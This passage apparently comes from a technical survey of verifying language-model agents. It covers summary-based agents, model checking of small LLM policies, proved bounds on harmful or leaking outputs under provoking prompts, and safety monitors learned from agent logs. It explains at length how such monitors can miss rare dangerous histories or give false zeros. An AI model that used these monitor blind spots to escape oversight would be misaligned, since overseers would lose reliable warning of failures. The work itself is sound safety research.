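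The method replaces the deeper layers with a linear approximation, estimates the approximation's error from samples, and doubles that estimate for safety. Because the error is only estimated, these results are not proofs in the sense used so far. Zhang and colleagues also have a formula for a guaranteed limit on the error, but in a small test model that limit was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

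A more basic problem is that the region is too small to contain any other text of the same length. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. Running the model once on the original text therefore shows what it does on the only text of that length in the region. Zhang and colleagues also bounded a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, but only for attention patterns in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. One could also check those five known sentences by running the model on each of them.

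Another difficulty is that an agent's action usually consists of many tokens. If each token of a 50-token command has a probability between 0.9 and 1, the probability of the whole command lies between 0.005 and 1. An action such as "commit" also covers every command that would have that effect, whatever its message, so its probability is a sum over a huge number of texts.

### Letting the agent see only a summary

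The abstractions so far describe an agent that continues to read its full history. An alternative is to replace the history with a short summary and let the agent act on that. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, look for such summaries for one fixed agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which they treat as a black box. A Python program $\phi$ updates the summary at each step from the previous summary, the latest observation and the last action:

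$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}).$$

The agent then sees the task and $s_t$, but not the history.

Language models also write the program. One model compares failed runs with runs of the full-history agent and describes what information was missing. Another revises the code or combines two earlier versions. A candidate program is acceptable if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as it does with its full history and reads less text than it did with the initial program. Among acceptable candidates, the search favors high success and short summaries. The search used 5,948 practice runs for ten families of tasks.

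Six of the families come from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with tasks such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it away. The other four are science tasks from ScienceWorld. The table shows some results on tasks held out from the search. Success rates are averages over three evaluations.

| Task family | Success, full history | Success, summary | Tokens read per step, full history | Tokens read per step, summary |
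|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 99% | 96% | 281 | 82 |
| Clean & Place | 70% | 73% | 519 | 245 |
| Heat & Place | 78% | 85% | 555 | 172 |
| Two Objects | 92% | 89% | 430 | 402 |
| Classification | 44% | 46% | 395 | 169 |
| Forces | 64% | 69% | 394 | 412 |

Over all 254 held-out tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with summaries and 80.2% with full histories. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 5.3 percentage points. An agent that saw only its most recent steps, in about as many tokens as the summary, succeeded 71.9% of the time. On a longer navigation task, the summary reduced the average text read per step from 3,967 tokens to 218. But for Two Objects and Forces, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

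The summaries also show that merging states can erase a single distinction on which most of an agent's success depends. In Clean & Place, the program records which objects are already clean. When Chittepu and colleagues hid this record from the agent, its success rate fell from 73% to 4%, because it kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent had never mentioned the record in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have shown that the record mattered.

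Preserving the success rate is a weaker requirement than preserving behavior. Chittepu and colleagues prove that

$$J_{\text{full}}-J_\phi\;\le\;|J_{\text{full}}-J_\phi|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{TV}_t\big],$$

where $J_{\text{full}}$ and $J_\phi$ are the success rates with the full history and with the summary, and $\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance between the two agents' action probabilities at step $t$. The search only tries to keep the left-hand side small. This allows shorter summaries, since many different routes lead to success, but a summary that passes the test may still make the agent do something harmful on the way to its goal. The right-hand side would limit any change in behavior, but it grows quickly: with an average distance of 0.1 over 40 steps it is 4, which is vacuous. The success rates themselves are estimates from a modest number of runs.

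Chittepu and colleagues' design removes one obstacle to verification, though they don't attempt it. If the model sees only the task and the summary, all histories of that task with the same summary lead to the same action probabilities. Training a controller on whole cells has the same effect. A tester could then estimate these probabilities by calling the model repeatedly on one summary, without bounding a transformer's outputs over a region of inputs. The result would apply only to an agent that uses the summary with that particular model. In a test with another model, Qwen-3.5-397B, the summaries worked about as well as full histories, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that a different model may need information that the summary leaves out.

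The number of summaries can still be large. The Pick & Place program records, among other things, which places the agent has searched and where it is now. With 20 places, those two records alone allow about 21 million combinations, and making 1,000 calls for each would take about 21 billion calls. The same summary can also describe different surroundings. The mug may be in the next drawer in one kitchen and in a cupboard across the room in another, so the chance of finding it in the next step is 1 in the first kitchen and 0 in the second. An interval narrower than [0, 1] for that step would require a model of the kitchens the agent may encounter.

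## What has been verified exactly about language models?

Long histories and unknown environments are no longer a problem if the agent sees only the current state of a world whose rules are fully known. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for this case. The user supplies a Markov decision process that models the task, a prompt template, a rule for reading an action out of the model's reply, and a requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements such as "the probability of ever running out of fuel is below 0.1".

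The tool asks the language model for an action in the starting state, adds every state that action can lead to, and asks again in each new state until no more appear. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, and the model checker Storm computes its failure probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), which checks policies that language models have written, notes that Storm computes this probability from the whole chain, not from sampled paths. The probability is correct up to a small numerical error.

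### Four queries on a frozen lake

One of the test worlds is Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with cells numbered 0 to 15 from the top left. The agent starts at 0 and has to reach a frisbee at 15 without falling through the holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the chosen direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is. The prompt explains the task, gives the current position and asks for one word: LEFT, DOWN, RIGHT or UP.

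If the model outputs UP at position 0, the agent hits an edge and stays at position 0 with probability 2/3, and slips to position 1 with probability 1/3. The tool then queries the model at position 1, where UP leads to 0, 1 or 2. At position 2 it leads to 1, 2 or 3, and at position 3 to 2 or 3. No new positions appear, so the chain is complete after four queries, with four states and ten transitions. None of the four states is a hole, so the probability of falling into one is 0.

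Gross and colleagues don't list the models' answers, but they report four states, ten transitions and no risk of falling in for Mistral 7B, and only a policy that stays in the top row produces those figures. Staying there kept Mistral from falling in, but it also kept it from reaching the frisbee.

| Policy | States | Transitions | Time | Probability of falling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 10 | 0.5 s | 0 |
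| Gemma 3n | 17 | 39 | 3 s | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 39 | 14 s | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 38 | 13 s | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 39 | 15,276 s | 0.98 |
| Network trained on the task | 14 | 34 | under 1 s | 0.18 |

Llama's figures match those of a policy that always answers RIGHT, whose chain also has 17 states, 38 transitions and a failure probability of 0.97. The trained network reaches the frisbee with probability 0.82, the highest any policy can achieve on this ice. All five language models are small enough to run on a desktop computer, so their scores are weak evidence about larger models.

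In a second task, a taxi had to reach a gas station before its fuel ran out. None of the language models' chains branched at random in this task, so each model's taxi was certain either to run out or not to, and three of the five ran out. The largest chain, with 691 states, came from a stock-trading game in which Llama went bankrupt with probability 0.15. It took 11 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model's replies. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before each answer, hit the five-hour limit on the same game.

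### Why one query per state is enough

The fixed prompt and the lack of memory keep the number of states small, because every route to position 1 produces the same prompt.

A language model normally draws its tokens at random, so one reply shows only one of the actions it might take. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gives the same reply, and one reply per state is enough to determine the model's action. Their result therefore covers only the policy that this seed produces. A model that answers UP at position 1 with probability 0.9 and DOWN otherwise may look safe under one seed and move towards the hole at position 5 under another. To check the random policy itself, the tool would need the token probabilities, which the software that ran the models did not provide at the time.

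The same prompt may get different replies on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to dynamic batching, in which the server processes several users' requests together in changing groups. The grouping slightly changes how the arithmetic is rounded. *MarginGate* (2026) found that this occasionally changes a token even under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, and that the changes occur where two tokens are almost equally likely.

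The verification result also depends on the program that reads the model's reply. In the taxi task, two of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained no valid action, so the tool substituted a default action. The taxi never ran out of fuel, but this may be partly due to the substitutions.

### A small tree of texts

Checking what a language model may write requires the model being checked to include the random choice of tokens. Its states are texts, as in the chain over contexts described earlier. There are too many texts to check them all, so a program has to cut off most branches of the tree of possible texts, and its bound is sound only if it accounts for the probability of the branches it cut.

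Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb had already built such trees with LLMCHECKER, the tool from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). At each step, LLMCHECKER keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $\alpha$ or it has kept $k$ tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state, and it stops after $L$ tokens.

In an example with $\alpha=0.8$, $k=2$ and $L=2$, X is a forbidden token. The first token is A with probability 0.60, B with probability 0.25, and something else with probability 0.15. After A, the next token is C with probability 0.70 or X with probability 0.20. After B, the next token is D with probability 0.90, which alone exceeds $\alpha$.

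| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A C, allowed | 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.420 |
| A X, forbidden | 0.60 × 0.20 | 0.120 |
| B D, allowed | 0.25 × 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Cut off | 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 | 0.235 |

The tree proves that the model writes X with probability at least 0.12. The upper bound assumes that every cut branch contains X, which gives 0.12 + 0.235 = 0.355. Rescaling the kept branches' probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.157, which is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

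LLMCHECKER does not rescale the probabilities that remain after truncation, so the probability it computes that something *eventually* appears is a valid lower bound for the full model. The paper does not report the discarded probability or an upper bound. It calls its results exact, but they are exact only for the truncated process.

The discarded share can be large. If the cap $k$ never takes effect, the tree keeps at least $\alpha^L$ of the probability over $L$ tokens. This lower bound is 0.33 for $\alpha=0.8$ and five tokens, and 0.006 for $\alpha=0.6$ and ten tokens, the values used in one of the experiments.

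Given the opening "The player won because", Mistral 7B produced a male-associated text within five tokens with probability 0.0365 and a female-associated one with probability 0.0030. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model leans male. But these figures are lower bounds, with up to 0.67 of the probability discarded, or more if the cap took effect, so the true figures could be in the opposite order. A lower bound is more useful for showing that a model produces particular text. For example, given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma 7B continued with text very close to the original with probability at least 0.33.

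The Mistral tree had 255,085 states. Encoding it took more than six hours, and Storm needed another seven.

### Adding the discarded probability back

The same three researchers supply the missing half in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, with a theorem that applies the reasoning of the small tree in general. For any property of completed texts,

$$P_{\text{kept}}\;\le\;P_{\text{true}}\;\le\;P_{\text{kept}}+P_{\text{cut}}.$$

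A refinement loop then reopens the cut branches with the highest probability, which narrows the range.

Their main test was a four-layer network with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that reads a description of a machine part and lists the manufacturing steps. Averaged over the test inputs, the probability of a well-formed plan lay between 0.974 and 1.000 for the version trained on 70% of the data, and between 0.128 and 0.991 for a version trained on 1%. Refinement helped the second version proportionally less, although it had more discarded probability to recover. On 50 sample inputs, five rounds lowered the median discarded probability from 0.027 to 0.021 for the first version and from 0.929 to 0.919 for the second. A poorly trained model spreads its probability over many unlikely texts, so reopening a few branches recovers little of it.

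For every version trained on at least 10% of the data, no kept plan had its steps in the wrong order, but the paper warns that a discarded plan might. By the theorem, the probability of a plan with its steps in the wrong order is at most the discarded share, which averaged 0.026 for the best version.

A larger network, with 87 million parameters, writes descriptions of molecules from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its trees for texts of at most 20 tokens had 13,150 states on average and took about nine minutes per prompt.

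### Searching the likeliest texts first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the tree in a different order. It keeps a list of unresolved texts and always takes the most likely one. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER extends it with one *forward pass*, a run of the model that gives the probabilities of all next tokens. If the text is complete, a checker classifies it as acceptable or not. At any moment, the failure probability is at least the total probability of the unacceptable texts found so far, and at most 1 minus that of the acceptable ones. For speed, BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens but counts their probability as unresolved, so both bounds stay sound.

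Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among programs that extend one text per pass, those using this order need the fewest passes to resolve every text more likely than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text, but not their total probability. In their example, a toy model that writes shell commands, no unresolved text had a probability above 0.08, but their total probability was 0.33.

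The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts, each with an ordinary request after instructions meant to provoke a bad response. A response fails the privacy task if it contains an email address from a leaked collection, and it fails the toxicity task if an automatic classifier flags any part of it. The table gives proved bounds on the failure probability, averaged over the prompts.

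| Model | Privacy, up to 16 tokens | Toxicity, up to 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.483 to 0.487 | 0.092 to 0.316 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.464 to 0.473 | 0.683 to 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.487 to 0.530 | 0.606 to 0.996 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 to 0.534 | 0.214 to 0.434 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.477 to 0.490 | 0.763 to 0.978 |

The privacy bounds are tight because the model has to output a single address and usually has only a few candidates. Computing them took 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt. The toxicity bounds are wider because a sentence can continue in many ways, and they took about 540 passes and two minutes per prompt. Even so, they prove that Llama-3.3-70B gives a toxic response with probability above 0.1 on at least 279 of the 300 prompts. Sampling responses at random and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones also gives proven bounds, but it took more computation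 and showed that the probability exceeds 0.1 for only 34 prompts.

Proving a model safe is harder, because the unresolved probability also has to be small. On a third task, writing code without known security flaws, the average gap between the bounds for Qwen3-4B shrank slowly as the tolerance fell.

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 |
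| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 |

If this trend continued, a gap of 0.01 would take tens of millions of passes per prompt. Sampling gives a much lower upper limit with far fewer passes, but the limit holds only at a chosen confidence level. If about 3,000 independent responses contain no failure, the failure probability is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens per response, this takes about 96,000 passes, and the number of responses needed doesn't grow with their length.

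The gap also depends on how the deployed system picks its tokens. The figures above are for the model's unmodified probabilities. With a common setting that sharpens the distribution and keeps at most 20 tokens at each step, the code gap for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.011 after about 305 passes. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible text, so the gap is zero after 27 passes. These bounds apply only while the deployed system keeps the same settings, and anyone who downloads an open model can change those settings.

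The rounding problem affects even these proofs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run without changing anything, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities. The proofs are sound for the probabilities that the program received.

### Proving that a rare failure is possible

A partial tree can also prove that something very unlikely is possible. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer the search towards harmful texts. They compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, take the difference of the averages as a direction, and extend the texts that are both likely and aligned with it. The direction may be a poor guide without harming the proof, since the total probability of any distinct harmful texts is a valid lower bound. (As printed,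 their pseudocode doesn't remove a text from the search after counting it, so a program that followed it literally could count some texts repeatedly.)

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive and restricted to its ten most likely tokens at each step. The search proved that the response names one of three listed chemicals with a probability of at least 0.0000004. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no such response and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.052. The proof shows that the model can produce such a response, but the true probability could still lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude.

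*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a similar one-sided bound for the probability that a model reproduces a given passage almost word for word. It reports that beam search tends to find more of that probability than sampling does on a small budget.

Neither BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, nor the search by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues gives an upper bound on harm, so neither can show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on each of 50 toxicity prompts. For Gemma-3-12B, the search showed 20 of the prompts to be risky, and BEAVER showed 47.

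### Other prompts and longer texts

Each of these proofs covers a single prompt, or the few prompts that a small world can generate. Changing one word of a prompt creates a new tree with new probabilities, and nothing proved about the old tree applies to the new one. The manufacturing planner largely avoids this problem because only 7,840 part descriptions exist, so a program could check them all.

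For larger sets of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combine proof with sampling. They drew their 300 privacy prompts at random from a pool of 10,000 that they had generated from templates. From the proved verdicts they conclude, with 95% confidence, that for every model at least 42% of the prompts in the pool cause it to leak an address with probability above 0.1. This result doesn't establish whether any particular prompt outside the sample is risky. The method gives no upper limit on the share of risky prompts, because it counts undecided ones as not risky.

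Output length is a harder limit. If a search resolves 99.9% of the probability at each token, it has resolved 97% after 32 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and almost nothing after 10,000. Reasoning models already produce outputs too long for such a search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded probabilities only for the answer that follows. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, they took 164 samples in which the code drafted during the reasoning passed the security checker. In 80 of them, they proved that the final answer had a probability above 0.1 of failing the checker. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the dangerous line.

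An agent that answers in one word from a fixed prompt avoids the problem of length, and proved bounds on its answers could supply the intervals for an interval Markov chain. But the resulting guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. Suppose a program has proved that a model on the frozen lake answers UP with probability at least 0.99 in each position of the top row. Any other answer takes the agent out of that row with probability 1/3, so it leaves with probability at most 0.0033 per step. The chance of leaving, and therefore of falling in, within 100 steps is at most 0.28, and without a step limit the bound is 1.

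## What do Markov models learned from agent logs guarantee?

Almost every agent leaves a log of what it did, and several research groups build Markov models from such logs in roughly the same way. Someone chooses a short list of predicates, such as "the tests have passed". A program checks every logged situation against the list, which turns each run into a sequence of abstract states. It then counts how often one state follows another. Dividing these counts by the number of visits gives the transition probabilities of a Markov chain or an MDP, and a model checker computes the probability of failure from any state.

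Learning a Markov model from logs requires no analysis of the language model or its surroundings, so it works for agents of any size. But a log contains only what the agent has done so far, so the learned model isn't guaranteed to be a sound abstraction, which must cover everything the agent can do.

### Counting around a stove

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses the recipe to build a monitor that warns of failures before they happen. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long, so there are at most eight abstract states. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the chain's probability for that transition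 is 31/184, or about 0.17.

Some transitions never occur in the logs, and a plain count would give them probability 0. ProbGuard therefore uses *Laplace smoothing*, which adds 1 to the count of every transition that the user has not declared impossible:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ counts the moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ counts all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$. After 30 visits without a failure, with three possible successors, the smoothed failure probability is 1/33, or about 0.03. Smoothing avoids a false zero, but the estimate isn't an upper limit on the true probability, which could be as high as 0.095 at 95% confidence.

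While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the agent receives a message with the rule it may break and the transition that makes this likely.

### What certification would take

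Wang and colleagues also state a PAC guarantee for the fitted chain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure probability computed from it is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The guarantee applies once the logs contain enough visits to every state $i$:

$$n_i\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{11}{10}B\Big)^2\cdot\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\cdot\Big[\frac14-\Big(\max_j\Big|\frac12-\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\Big|-\frac23\varepsilon\Big)^2\Big],$$

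where $|S|$ is the number of states. Most of this formula is the ordinary cost of estimating a probability. The unusual part is the conditioning number $B$, which measures how much a small error in one transition can grow in the final answer.

Suppose a driving model stays in one state with probability 0.99998 at each step and otherwise moves to "collision" or "arrived", with probability 0.00001 each. The car eventually collides with probability 1/2. If the chance of a collision per step is instead estimated as 0.00002, an error of 0.00001, the computed probability of an eventual collision rises to 2/3, an error of about 0.17. In this example, $B$ is 50,000.

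With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and eight states, the condition requires between about 90 and 350 visits to each state if $B=1$. A system with a computed failure probability of 0.01 could still fail with probability 0.11. For the household models, Wang and colleagues measured values of $B$ from 1 to 481 and report that certification would take between 530 and 100,000 traces. The figure of 100,000 looks too low, because with $B=481$ their condition requires at least 20 million visits to each state, so each trace would have to visit every state about 200 times on average.

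For the driving models, $B$ was between $10^7$ and $10^8$, because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. With eight states and the lower value of $B$, the condition requires about $9\times10^{15}$ visits to each state. The driving software records ten states a second, so collecting that many visits to one state would take over 25 million years.

Wang and colleagues call this impractical and use unsmoothed frequencies for driving. They also drop the guarantee that covers all properties at once and keep only one for the safety property that the monitor checks, which needs between 185 and 1,016 traces. The lower figure is also the number of independent runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate any single probability within 0.1 at 95% confidence. The two match because, if every trace begins in the same state and ends in either success or failure, the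 failure probability that an unsmoothed chain gives for the starting state is exactly the share of traces that failed. Counting failed runs would therefore give the same number with the same guarantee.

A monitor needs the learned Markov chain to estimate failure probabilities at intermediate states, where its estimates can be misleading. Suppose half of the logged runs go from Start through A and B to Failure, and the other half go from Start through C and B to Success. The chain merges all visits to B and gives it a failure probability of 1/2. It therefore gives Start, A and C a probability of 1/2 too. This is correct for Start, but every logged run through A failed and every run through C succeeded.

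The PAC theorem assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the present one, because it compares the fitted chain with a "true" chain on the same abstract states. In the example, the state after B also depends on the state before B, so no true chain on these states exists and the theorem does not apply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

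### A useful monitor

The driving tests used 30 traces per scenario, which Wang and colleagues say is far fewer than certification requires. The tests ran in a simulator on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in the safe test runs, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, and the shortest lead was less than the 0.1 seconds that the monitor's calculation takes.

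Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning time to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then raised an alarm in every safe scenario, compared with 75% of them at 0.5. Scores like these can help rank situations by danger even if the probabilities are wrong.

The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each chain again came from 30 traces.

| Monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
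|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping it at the same threshold made unsafe runs even rarer, but largely by preventing the agent from finishing its tasks. These are good results for a monitor that needs only 30 runs and about 200 lines of code for a new type of task.

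These results are still rates measured on a particular set of tasks. With warnings at a threshold of 0.9, 14.07% of runs were unsafe, so the threshold does not guarantee that at most 10% will be. The agent can ignore a warning, and if it heeds one, its behavior changes and the chain, which was learned from runs without warnings, no longer describes it.

Other learned monitors are supported by the same kind of evidence. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor on complete runs to stop new ones early. On a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B, the monitor cut token use by 34%, with a false-positive rate of 13.64%.

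### Two reasons for leaving the kitchen

The difficulty with B also arises when one of the histories is rare, and then it is much harder to notice. Take the abstract state "stove on, agent out of the kitchen, away for less than ten minutes". Suppose that in 99% of the logged visits the agent has gone to fetch a plate, and it always returns in time. In the other 1%, the user has asked for help with the groceries, and the agent stays away too long with probability 0.5. The fitted failure probability is

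$$0.99\times0+0.01\times0.5=0.005.$$

The figure of 0.005 is correct only as an average over the mix of visits in the logs. The probability is 0.5, a hundred times as high, for a user who always asks for help with the groceries while something is cooking, and 0 for everyone else.

More data of the same kind make the problem worse, as with the earlier obstacle detector. After 10,000 visits with 50 failures, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.0037 to 0.0066, which excludes both true values.

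The error also carries over to longer periods. If the state comes up ten times in each household, the chain gives a 0.049 chance of at least one failure. The actual chance is 0.999 in a household that always needs help with the groceries and 0 in the others. If 1% of households are of the first kind, about 1% of all households will have at least one failure, so the chain's figure is also too high as an average across households.

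A sound interval must cover every history that fits the label, as with the coding agent earlier, so here it must run from 0 to at least 0.5. If a user might ask the agent to wait outside for a delivery, and the agent would then stay away too long with probability 0.9, the interval must reach 0.9. Counting can't establish the upper end because it gives no information about histories that never occurred.

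Adding a predicate for whether the user has asked for help elsewhere would separate the two histories. The rare history would then have 100 of the 10,000 visits, enough for an interval from 0.40 to 0.60 on its failure probability. But someone has to think of that predicate, and each new state may itself merge histories that differ in some other way. Another option is to limit the grocery history's share of visits. If that share can never exceed 5%, the average failure probability is at most 0.025. This bound would apply to the users as a group, but the user who always asks for help would still face a failure probability of 0.5.

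Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the same averaging in a general setting where an agent learns a model from abstract states only. They show that the fitted transition probabilities approach an average of the merged states' probabilities, weighted by how often the agent was in each state. They also show that merging makes the samples depend on each other, even if the underlying system is a Markov chain.

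In their example, an abstract state A contains states 1 and 2. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, while for state 2 these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. Starting from state 1, the second departure from A leads to B with probability $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$, but this probability rises to 0.6 if the first departure also led to B. The departures are therefore not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality and similar results that assume independent samples don't apply directly.

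Starre and colleagues fix this with an inequality for *martingales*, sequences in which each new error averages zero given everything that came before. With eight abstract states, their bound requires about 6,800 visits to a state with a given action to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the fitted probabilities differ from the weighted average by at most 0.1 in total. This makes the learned average trustworthy, but it doesn't cover the individual states behind it. In the kitchen example, it would confirm a value near 0.005 without revealing the 0.5. To extend the result to individual states, they assume that the abstraction merges only states with similar transition probabilities, which counts of abstract states cannot confirm.

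### Building the states automatically

In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), a developer lists the states by hand, and a background program updates an MDP while the agent works. The model checker Storm then recomputes values such as the highest probability of success or the lowest expected number of steps. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent with 14 tools that fixes software bugs. The learned model might show that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. Koohestani concedes that this kind of monitoring cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

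*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written list with a decision tree. At each tool call, a program records selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. *TriCEGAR* builds the tree by finding the question about these variables that best predicts which tool the agent will use next, splitting the data on the answer, and repeating. Each leaf becomes an abstract state. Splitting this way separates histories that lead to different tools, but it can group histories that lead to the same tool even if their risks are very different.

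The transition probabilities are unsmoothed frequencies, so any transition that never occurred in the logs has probability 0 in the model. If a state leads directly to failure once in 1,000 visits on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 visits contain no such failure. The model's risk of failure for that step is then exactly 0.

The two standard queries are also optimistic. They return the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all choices of tool, which are the probabilities for an agent that always picks the best tool. Someone checking a finished agent needs the highest probability of failure, and even that would be the worst case only among behaviors in the logs.

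TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided refinement, but it treats a counterexample as spurious if no logged run supports it, whereas the standard method requires that the concrete system cannot follow it. In the log with the runs through A, B and C, the model contains the path from C through B to Failure, which no run took. The program would split B into two states, one for runs from A and one for runs from C, and the second would have a failure probability of 0. If the agent can fail after C but happened not to in those runs, the split removes a real failure from the model. Koohestani and colleagues say they use this test to decide where to refine, and that it gives no guarantee about unobserved runs.

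They had also not yet built the refinement loop. The prototype learned the first tree, fitted the MDP and ran the queries. In a test with 1,000 normal traces of random file operations and 1,000 traces with inserted anomalies, it detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reads to writes, but it gave many false alarms for the ratios. They attribute these false alarms to abstract states that merge too much.

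*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the labels. The language model groups an agent's commands and their results into categories such as "found a file that can be exploited". An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the labeled runs in a tree and merges branches that continue in similar ways. Two situations with the same label can therefore remain separate states if the runs continue differently. This addresses the merging problem, but only if the difference shows up in the data. A history that occurs in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of being absent from the 20 runs used for each Markov model.

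The agent in these tests broke into 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. One chain had 57 states and was learned from 20 runs of at most 20 steps each, so the agent visited each state at most about seven times on average. That is far too few visits to estimate probabilities reliably, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mainly use the chains to explain and transfer strategies. They reduced the 57-state chain to seven states that show how the agent usually succeeds. Step-by-step hints from the chains also raised the success rate of a much smaller model, Ministral 14B, from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave formal verification of the chains to future work.

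A good fit to the logs can also hide differences between agents. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, a single finite-state machine reproduced the runs of four language models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The tools, tasks and prompts apparently determine which steps can follow each other, whichever model is used. We can't tell which model fails more often from a machine that accepts every model's runs.

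### Checking whether the logs fit a chain

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, test the Markov assumption before using the chain. Their program, TraceToChain, groups the steps of each run into clusters, fits a chain that ends in success or failure, and applies two checks. The first is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts they should take. The second compares the chain with a second-order model, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The richer model always fits the data at least as well, so the comparison penalizes it for its extra parameters:

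$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}=2(k_2-k_1)-2(\ell_2-\ell_1).$$

Here $k$ is the number of free parameters in each model, and $\ell$ is the log-probability the model assigns to the logs. The program keeps the simple chain only if $\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}}$ is positive and the first test finds no significant difference.

Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of artificial traces from a process that depended on the last two states. The test of success times rejected none of them, but the second check, the comparison of models, rejected all 15. The combined check also accepted all 30 sets generated from a first-order chain.

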